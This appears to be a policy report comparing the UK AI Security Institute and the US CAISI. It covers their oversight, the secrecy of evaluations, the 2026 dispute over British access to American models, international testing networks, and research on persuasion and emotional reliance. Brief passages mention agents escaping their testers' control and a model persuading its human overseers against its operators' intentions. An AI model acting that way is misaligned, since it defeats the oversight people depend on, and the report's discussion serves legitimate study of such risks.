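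Parliament's arrangements for overseeing AISI are less settled. The Commons science committee was the natural choice while AISI was part of the science ministry. Now that AISI is in the Cabinet Office, oversight would normally fall to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which deals mainly with the civil service and the constitution. The Public Accounts Committee can examine AISI's spending, and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy can examine how its work fits the government's wider plans.

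None of these committees routinely sees classified material. The Intelligence and Security Committee does, under the Justice and Security Act 2013, and it oversees GCHQ. It could therefore ask GCHQ about secret work with AISI, but it has no automatic right to question AISI about the same project. The act lets the committee and the prime minister extend the committee's oversight to other security work through a memorandum, so they could add AISI's security work without new legislation.

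### The halt to CAISI's reports

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order on AI and cybersecurity, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the matter, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she did not explain the halt.

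There was a reasonable case for a pause, because the NSA was about to set a secret threshold of cyber capability and developers might have inferred it by comparing CAISI's published scores with how the government treated each model. But some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more control over evaluations, and both explanations could be true.

The July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that the halt was not complete, so the Associated Press overstated it when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. These exceptions did not cover propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing information on the subject. He cited reports that it was missing from the centre's latest work, according to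 House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026). The omission is surprising, because the administration had specifically asked for that research in 2025. It also suggests that officials did not simply let through whatever made China look bad.

Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported on 27 July that NIST would use exclusive data on a new testing platform to grade models' performance in selected areas. The platform would be another exception only if NIST used it to publish named models' scores on dangerous abilities, and no such scores are known.

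NIST had also withheld work before national security became the reason. In October 2024 it ran an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, for example by giving false information or exposing private data. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) says the report on the exercise was ready near the end of Biden's presidency, but NIST withheld it after Trump took office because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. The report also found weaknesses in NIST's own guidance for evaluating AI, so withholding it left companies without advice on how to improve their tests.

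### A framework nobody outside can read

The June order gave officials until 1 August to complete the framework for testing models' cyber capabilities. A White House official said that officials had met the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

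Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The article also cites a Politico report that the tests would cover only the best American models. That limit suggests an innocent explanation for the July exceptions, since reports on Chinese models would not have revealed how the government planned to judge American ones.

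By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework's secrecy, which the advocacy group Protect Democracy had also criticised (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026), and no public version is known to have appeared since.

The public may not learn much through American information law. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified documents, confidential business information and many internal discussions about policy. A separate law lets the NSA withhold even unclassified information about its activities. CAISI's records are easier to request because it is part of NIST. But if its staff move to the White House, some of their papers could become presidential records, which the public generally cannot request until five years after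 the president leaves office.

### Questions from Congress

Congress began asking about the halt within weeks. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was among the first to object. On 30 June he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI resume publication (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Budd (2026) argued that the centre's research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks. He asked for publication "to the extent possible", which would still let CAISI withhold real secrets.

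In early August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked how the administration assesses frontier models and decides whether to limit access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The U.S. Senate (2026) published what appears to be their letter, which is addressed to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. The senators may have written to all six because nobody had said publicly who was in charge.

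Kratsios told the House science committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. More money would help the centre run tests, but the public would learn little from them unless the White House also lifted the restriction on publishing.

Members of the minority party can write letters but usually can't force an answer. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department had not produced "a single responsive document" or formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. Her complaint, described in the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), covers the whole department and does not mention CAISI. Lutnick's silence about the centre may therefore reflect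 a general refusal to answer her rather than particular secrecy about AI.

Lofgren gave the department until 6 November to reply. On 12 November, after the Democrats had won the House, she told more than 30 agencies, companies and individuals to preserve their records. She warned that the committee might treat a failure to do so as obstruction of Congress (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026).

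Lofgren is expected to chair the committee from January 2027, when she could issue subpoenas instead of requests, but CAISI may not be an early priority. The main targets she described to FedScoop were cuts to research grants, withheld science funds and the reorganisation of the Environmental Protection Agency (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). She did list AI among her priorities for legislation. The committee could use Obernolte's bill for the centre to require a public summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, with an exception for classified details. A subpoena might produce last year's reports, but this requirement would also cover future ones.

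### When secrecy is worth the loss of trust

The case for secrecy is strongest for the contents of a test, which developers and attackers could both exploit. Semafor's columnist adds that the framework's real use may be to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. The government would want to keep that knowledge private because it could help it attack and defend computer networks. He also doubts that there is much to hide yet, since nobody can certify a model as safe and the companies know more about AI safety than the government.

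If he is right about the framework's purpose, it does little to reassure the public, because the government may learn a great deal about a model and still give a hospital, for example, no reason to trust it. An opinion article, Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that evaluations are meant to let someone independent check the developer's claims. If the criteria and the evaluators are secret, people may suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or lost it for lack of them. The article recommends withholding details that help attackers and publishing the rest, including the definition of a covered model.

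That approach is better, but a precise threshold would help developers stay just below it. The government could still publish the types of ability it measures, how many models it has tested and how often developers changed a model as a result, because none of this would help anyone hack a network.

American officials' choice of which results to publish is also hard to explain by a fear of helping attackers. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight, so a criminal who reads that one of them is good at hacking can download it. With a closed American model, the developer can strengthen the safeguards after a bad result. If officials mainly wanted to prevent misuse, they should have been more cautious about publishing results for the Chinese models. A wish to protect the classified framework, or American companies' reputations, explains their choices better.

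Openness lets other people find errors in a result. They can do this for AISI's cyber results, but hardly at all for its laboratory studies in biology.

### The same label with opposite results

Both governments describe this work as national security. AISI has published more about named models since it was renamed, while CAISI has published almost nothing about named American models. The national security label is therefore not enough to cause secrecy. The presence of intelligence officials isn't enough either, because a former GCHQ officer was running AISI when it published most of its reports on named models.

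The timing in the US points to other causes. CAISI published three reports in its first year under the new name, and stopped only when models had become good at hacking and the White House was giving security officials more control over testing. Commercial interests may also have mattered, because most of the leading models are American and a critical report therefore hurts the US more than the UK.

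The national security label probably made the halt easier to impose, since officials who invoke it face less pressure to give a detailed reason. A British minister could stop AISI's reports with an instruction like the one CAISI received, because no law requires AISI to publish anything.

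## Working with other governments

A government may share test results with an ally even if it does not publish them. In AISI's founding paper, DSIT hoped that evidence on the risks of advanced AI would prepare the way for "technically grounded international governance". By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had signed a bilateral agreement, carried out two joint tests and joined a network with eight other members.

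### The UK-US memorandum

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Under it, the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to develop a common approach to testing, share information about models' abilities and risks, and explore staff exchanges. They also planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. The memorandum was not legally binding. Neither institute could promise the other access to an unreleased model, because the models belonged to companies.

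The institutes soon went beyond what the memorandum required, testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and publishing joint reports in November and December 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, so comparing the results could reveal mistakes. The companies had agreed to work with both institutes, and there is no sign that AISI needed the White House's permission.

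Cooperation continued after both bodies changed their names. In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the UK and the US signed a technology agreement in which they promised closer work between AISI and CAISI on measurement and the most capable models, and exchanges of staff. That December, newspapers reported that the US had suspended the agreement because of trade disputes. Their scientists evidently kept working together, since they published their joint study of Kimi K3 in July 2026. But that model is open-weight, so neither institute needed permission to test it. They appear to have published no joint report on an American model since the one on o1.

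### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They wanted to coordinate research, agree on good practice for tests, develop common ways to interpret the results, and include countries at different stages of development.

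The network has described three joint exercises:

| Date | Models | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, use of several languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore |
| July 2025 | Open and closed models working as agents | Data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore and the UK |

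For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. They found that safeguards varied between languages, and that a model grading the answers did not always agree with a human grader. Few national institutes could have checked all ten languages alone. The third exercise focused more on how to test AI agents than on how the agents scored.

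These exercises help governments measure the same thing in the same way, but they are of little use in deciding whether a company should release a new model. Ten governments can hardly agree on a method, run it and compare results in the few days a developer may allow before a release. The network mostly used models and benchmarks that were already public, so it did not have to settle who may see an unreleased model.

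In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name describes the network's joint exercises fairly well. The members dropped "safety", as the UK and US institutes had, but did not replace it with "security". That may have suited members such as Japan and Canada, which had not recast their own institutes, as well as the American administration, which disliked the word "safety".

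The US stayed in the network but seems to contribute much less. It chaired the first meeting and helped lead the first exercise, but the network's accounts of the second and third exercises list only the other nine members. The second exercise took place within weeks of Trump's return to office, so the change of administration is a better explanation than CAISI's new name and mandate, which came four months later.

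AISI also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries backed. On 29 January 2025, about two weeks before he renamed the institute, Kyle sent the first edition to Chi Onwurah's committee (Kyle, 2025). A second edition appeared in February 2026, and *Time* reported that the US had declined to back it. The UK therefore kept its main international commitments after renaming the institute, while American support for them weakened.

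### The refusal to sign in Paris

The third AI summit, in Paris, ended on 11 February 2025 with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China and India, but the UK and the US refused.

The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. The US gave no comparably detailed explanation. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and most observers took this as the American reason.

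The two objections were almost opposites, since Britain wanted more about serious risks and Vance wanted less regulation. Some critics suspected that Britain was keeping close to Trump, which the government denied. Kyle renamed AISI three days later and gave national security as the reason. This fits the government's explanation, but a government hoping to please Washington could have done the same. The practical loss was small, since the declaration was not binding and did not affect AISI's access to models.

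### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, AISI regularly received American models before the public did. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models at the time.

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September for a limited group of approved organisations that did not include AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. It also cites a Financial Times report that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before.

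In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that de Zoete stressed that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". Both statements can be true, because a tester can follow the general progress of the technology without seeing every model, though it can't check the models it hasn't seen.

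On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Politico's sources were an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the government wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models, and that this was already the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

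The next day an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (republished by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, and said that AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The news was awkward for Prime Minister Burnham, who had spent the week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" between countries and proposed a single set of global principles. Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

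On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind about Britain's testing of AI models. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In his Imperial College speech the next day, Narayan confirmed that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

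The word "retain" suggests that Britain never lost access. The Indian Express notes that ministers have never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan's one named example, Gemini, doesn't settle the matter either, because it belongs to Google and the reported request in September concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The table groups the main claims by how well the public evidence supports them.

| Claim | Evidence | Confirmed on the record? |
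|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 at launch | De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's announcement | Yes |
| The White House asked two companies to make AISI wait | Two unnamed sources in Politico and an unnamed British official in Bloomberg | No |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government | No |
| OpenAI withheld a particular model from AISI | No named model in the reports | No |
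| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Partly, through Narayan's remarks about talks with the US |
| AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Narayan's speech | Yes, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon |

Some reports claimed more than this evidence supports. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the September episode as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, although the reports identify only one withheld model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The other reports mostly describe a request. Nobody has published the request's date, so it might have come before or after the launch on 1 September.

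It is also unclear what ended the dispute. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which he said had helped ministers and technology executives talk to each other. Both accounts describe ministers and companies resolving the problem, and neither mentions the 2024 memorandum.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it has since had access to OpenAI's newest models. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI plans to try other companies' models on the Zero Energy range. AISI has published no known results for Mythos 5.1, so those tests could show whether its access to Anthropic's models has returned to normal.

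Narayan told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI could lose access again without any change in British policy. Taylor says the institute helps to keep Britain in touch with both the US and China while "treading a delicate path".

### How an ally's access became a state decision

AISI needed Anthropic's consent to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. After several steps, it apparently needed the White House's consent as well by September 2026.

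Models became good enough at hacking that a government could use them to find weaknesses in its own networks, or in someone else's. The US government therefore wanted access to new models first, so that it could repair the weaknesses they found. The June 2026 order provides for what *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes as an exclusive preview. An ally that received such a model on the first day could find the same flaws before the US had fixed them, so the US government also has a reason to control when everyone else, including its allies, gets the model.

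The US government has ways to make a voluntary arrangement work. Its export controls on Anthropic showed that it could treat foreign use of a model as an export that needs a licence. The law is unsettled (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Export rules were designed for goods and information that cross borders, but a foreign customer may use a model that stays on a computer in the US. A company unsure of the law therefore has good reason to ask the government first.

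Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the legal controls, but that the company was still coordinating with officials on access to Mythos 5 for "domestic and international partners". In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that companies would need government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official denied this, saying that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The official may have described the law correctly but understated the pressure on companies.

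Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that allies outside the process had to guess how the framework for reviewing models would work because it was unpublished. British ministers couldn't tell from published rules how long AISI might have to wait for a model or what would make one available.

The US can fairly argue that if it needs a few weeks to repair its own systems, a short delay for Britain would do less harm than a serious attack on American networks. AISI had also lost control of agents during a test in July, which might make an official hesitate to send it the next model. But the reported request applied to new models in general, and American developers had lost control of agents too. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.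 If he is right, keeping AISI out would do little to reduce the largest risk of theft.

The delay also hurts the US, because AISI finds faults that developers and American testers miss, as it did with Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AISI's tests are less intrusive than the inspections that the US rejected under the Biological Weapons Convention protocol, because the developer chooses what to give AISI and can cut off its access.

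It is hard to say how far recasting AI risk as national security work caused the dispute. An administration worried about American networks might have delayed AISI's access even if both institutes still had "safety" in their names. But the recasting had made such requests easier to justify, and these came from a security office. None of the reports mentions a role for CAISI, which had signed the 2024 memorandum under its old name. The dispute therefore weakens the claim that a civilian agreement between scientists protects access, at least when a security office on one side objects.

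### The case for security channels

The opposite argument is that treating AI as national security work should bring allies closer. Britain and the US have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, and with Australia, Canada and New Zealand they form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Its members have staff with security clearances, secure networks and long practice handling each other's secrets. GCHQ and the NSA can therefore exchange a list of unfixed flaws in a power grid more easily than civil servants at two science institutes can.

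Nuclear weapons offer a precedent that supports both views. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Britain then developed its own weapons. In 1958, the year after Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test, the two countries signed a defence agreement, still in force, that let them share weapon designs. Treating nuclear weapons as a security matter first ended the exchange and later led to one of the closest partnerships between any two states. But Britain waited 12 years, and regained access largely because it had something to offer. It has no frontier AI developer of its own today, so its best offer is probably AISI's skill at testing.

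The public evidence of cooperation on AI between the security agencies mostly concerns advice. The NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines on building secure AI systems in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The NSA, CISA and their Five Eyes partners issued joint guidance in 2024 on deploying AI systems and in 2025 on protecting AI data. None of these documents required any country to share a frontier model or its test results. This cooperation began before the recast, so the recast can't have created it.

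Members of the Five Eyes alliance were not exempt from the export controls of June 2026. New Zealand lost access along with everyone else when Anthropic cut off its models. *Mythos/Fable Revocation Response*, a request from the public under New Zealand's information law, asks the government for its correspondence with Five Eyes partners about the cut-off and any assessment of how the loss affected the country's cyber defences. The request shows what evidence would be useful, but it doesn't establish that such correspondence exists.

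American agencies may have passed classified results to GCHQ even while AISI waited for the models. That would have helped British cyber defence, and the public would probably never hear of it. But it would not have replaced AISI's work, because AISI's testers need the models themselves to look for any faults the American testers missed. Giving AISI access on a fixed date after the American review would meet both countries' needs better, but no such rule is public.

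RFJ reports that Burnham still hopes to conclude a global deal on AI and wants to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Trump's dislike of worldwide regulation makes a binding deal unlikely, though agreeing on shared testing methods, which the network already develops, would require a smaller concession from him.

### Talks between the US and China

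The US can cooperate on AI risk without sharing models. On 25 September 2026, a day after Politico's report about AISI, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", following Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The two sides planned another exchange by November.

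An incident channel serves rival governments much as Cold War hotlines did. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company from an American server, officials in Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, without handing over the model or explaining how it worked. The US and China had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so this type of cooperation also began before the UK and the US recast frontier AI risk as national security work in 2025.

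The channel requires less of the US than AISI's testing does. AISI needs access to some of America's most valuable technology to test unreleased models, but a rival needs only a working line and some reason to believe the warnings it receives.

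## Covering harms to society

A hiring program that marks down women can do harm without an attacker or a weapon, and so can a chatbot that a lonely person can't stop using. Such harms are hard to present as threats to national security, so one would expect them to have lost the most attention when the two governments recast AI risk as national security work.

### The work before 2025

AISI had started work on harms to society but hadn't got far. In 2023 DSIT planned tests for it that covered manipulation, privacy and discrimination. Early in 2024 the institute published a small case study in which it asked a language model to suggest careers for fictional teenagers. The suggestions changed with the social background of the teenager's family.

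In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the UK government announced a grant programme for research on how AI affects the systems society depends on. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* describes the programme's aim as developing protections "beyond the models". The institute later chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists financial markets, healthcare and transport among the systems at risk, so the programme concerned resilience more than fairness.

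The American record was longer, but most of it belonged to NIST rather than to the institute inside it:

- In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many of them made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones.
- In 2022 it published guidance on bias, which covered human judgement and institutions as well as data.
- In 2023 its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework made the management of harmful bias one of seven features of trustworthy AI.
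- In 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI, with false information among 12 risks, and a report on ways to label and detect synthetic content such as deepfakes.

### How ministers excluded bias and free speech

On 14 February 2025 the UK government announced that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In his letter to Onwurah ten days later, Kyle used the phrase "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which left room for further exclusions. In a milder statement to Parliament the same day, he said the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

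Excluding free speech from AISI's work probably ended very little testing, because DSIT had not listed it as a subject for testing in 2023. Kyle said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and through its work on AI assurance, which checks that a system does what its supplier claims. But the challenge had already picked its four winners in 2024, for projects in fields such as recruitment and healthcare. Neither programme tests frontier models for discrimination before release, so that part of AISI's early work has no clear successor.

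Outside groups objected at once. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy took the new remit to cover only harms with a clear perpetrator. That was a fair reading of Kyle's list, but AISI's later work did not fit it well.

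### Persuasion

The research agenda that AISI published after its renaming included "societal resilience" and "human influence", according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. The Human Influence team has a mandate to identify risks to people's agency and wellbeing, including from manipulation and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), according to a 2026 AISI job advertisement.

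*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments by the team, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table gives the change in agreement compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

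| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. Their row compares them only with AI conversations from the same experiment. By that measure, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching helped a little at most.

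The AI won mostly by writing more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had made things up.

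In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. Participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted about 15 minutes, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can persuade people in a single conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can shift a country's opinions.

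### Emotional reliance

AISI and Oxford researchers also studied what happens when people talk to a friendly AI every day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a direction *v* in a model's internal activations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They then added a multiple of it as the model wrote:

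*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the model's normal activation. At *λ* = 1 the model was warm and talked about its feelings, at *λ* = −1 it was cold and formal, and at zero it behaved as usual. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with the model at one of five levels of friendliness for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

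At first people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People using the relationship-seeking versions also reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They did not find these versions more helpful, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. A 6-point difference in sadness falls far short of addiction, though, and people who seek out a companion may react differently from people whom researchers assign one.

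In the year before the trial, a third of the 2,028 participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 4 per cent did so daily. AISI also looked at a large Reddit community devoted to AI companions. When the chatbots went down, users described "symptoms of withdrawal" such as anxiety and disrupted sleep, according to TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support*. People who post about an outage are probably among the most attached, so their posts are weak evidence about ordinary users.

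The AI Security Institute continued its work on influence in 2026. In April it published a paper on how the phrasing of a question affects sycophancy, and in May it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience.

Persuasion is an obvious subject for a security institute. A hostile state could use it in a covert campaign, and a model that no longer did what its operators intended might use it to win over its human overseers. AISI also studied emotional reliance, which involves no attacker. This may be partly because of its staff. Christopher Summerfield, who works at both AISI and Oxford, is an author of both studies.

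### The American changes

In the US, the fairness work came under pressure before the institute was renamed. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement for the institute's outside research partners. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It had also removed passages that encouraged partners to look for discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth, and to develop tools for tracing and labelling synthetic content.

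In July, the AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise its risk framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The recommendation doesn't mention harmful bias, so NIST could follow it and still keep its advice on that subject, and its consortium still has a task group on it. The plan also recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluations into guidance for forensic experts. This kept the part of the synthetic content work that concerns false evidence in court, but NIST's partners no longer had an instruction to help label deepfakes for the public.

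### Where the rest went

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of them gave evidence on 4 February 2026 to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published it as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The table compares them with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

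| Regulator | What it covers | Technical staff and resources | Power before a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office | Personal data in every industry | New powers to order technical reports at a company's expense | Companies must consult it on some high-risk uses of data, but it has no veto |
| Ofcom | Communications, including online platforms and search | About 100 technology experts and 60 AI specialists, who may overlap | None |
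| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination and human rights | Budget of £17.1 million, frozen since 2012 until a small rise due in 2026 | None |
| FTC (US) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Its own technologists, and power to demand information from companies | None |

None of them is known to have routine access to unreleased frontier models. Narayan told the same committee three weeks later that AISI often speaks to Ofcom and "complements" the regulators (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). Ofcom may get useful warnings this way, but talking to AISI doesn't enable it to run its own tests.

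The British regulators' powers also have gaps. Ofcom can't act on legal misinformation unless it falls within the rules protecting children. Some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act because they neither search the web nor connect users with each other, and ministers were seeking powers to cover them. When Onwurah asked whether anyone had checked for such gaps across all the regulators, Narayan said he had not seen a single review that did so.

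The FTC has been most active on chatbots and children. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on young users. It also enforces a 2025 law that requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. But under the Action Plan, the FTC had to review investigations begun under Biden to check whether they burdened AI companies too much.

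American states have gone further. California and New York require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, and Illinois has banned AI therapy without a licensed professional. In August 2026 Virginia's legislative commission on technology, JCOTS, published *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report on companionship and minors. Regulating discrimination has been harder. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, then postponed it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cited Colorado's as one that might force models to give false answers. None of these state laws lets officials test a frontier model before its release.

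### The criticism and the reply

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single statutory body to oversee AI. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* gives the main reasons: British law mostly applies once a system is in use, and regulators can neither test a system before release nor stop it. The regulators' evidence supports the second point, but they were less united on the first. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

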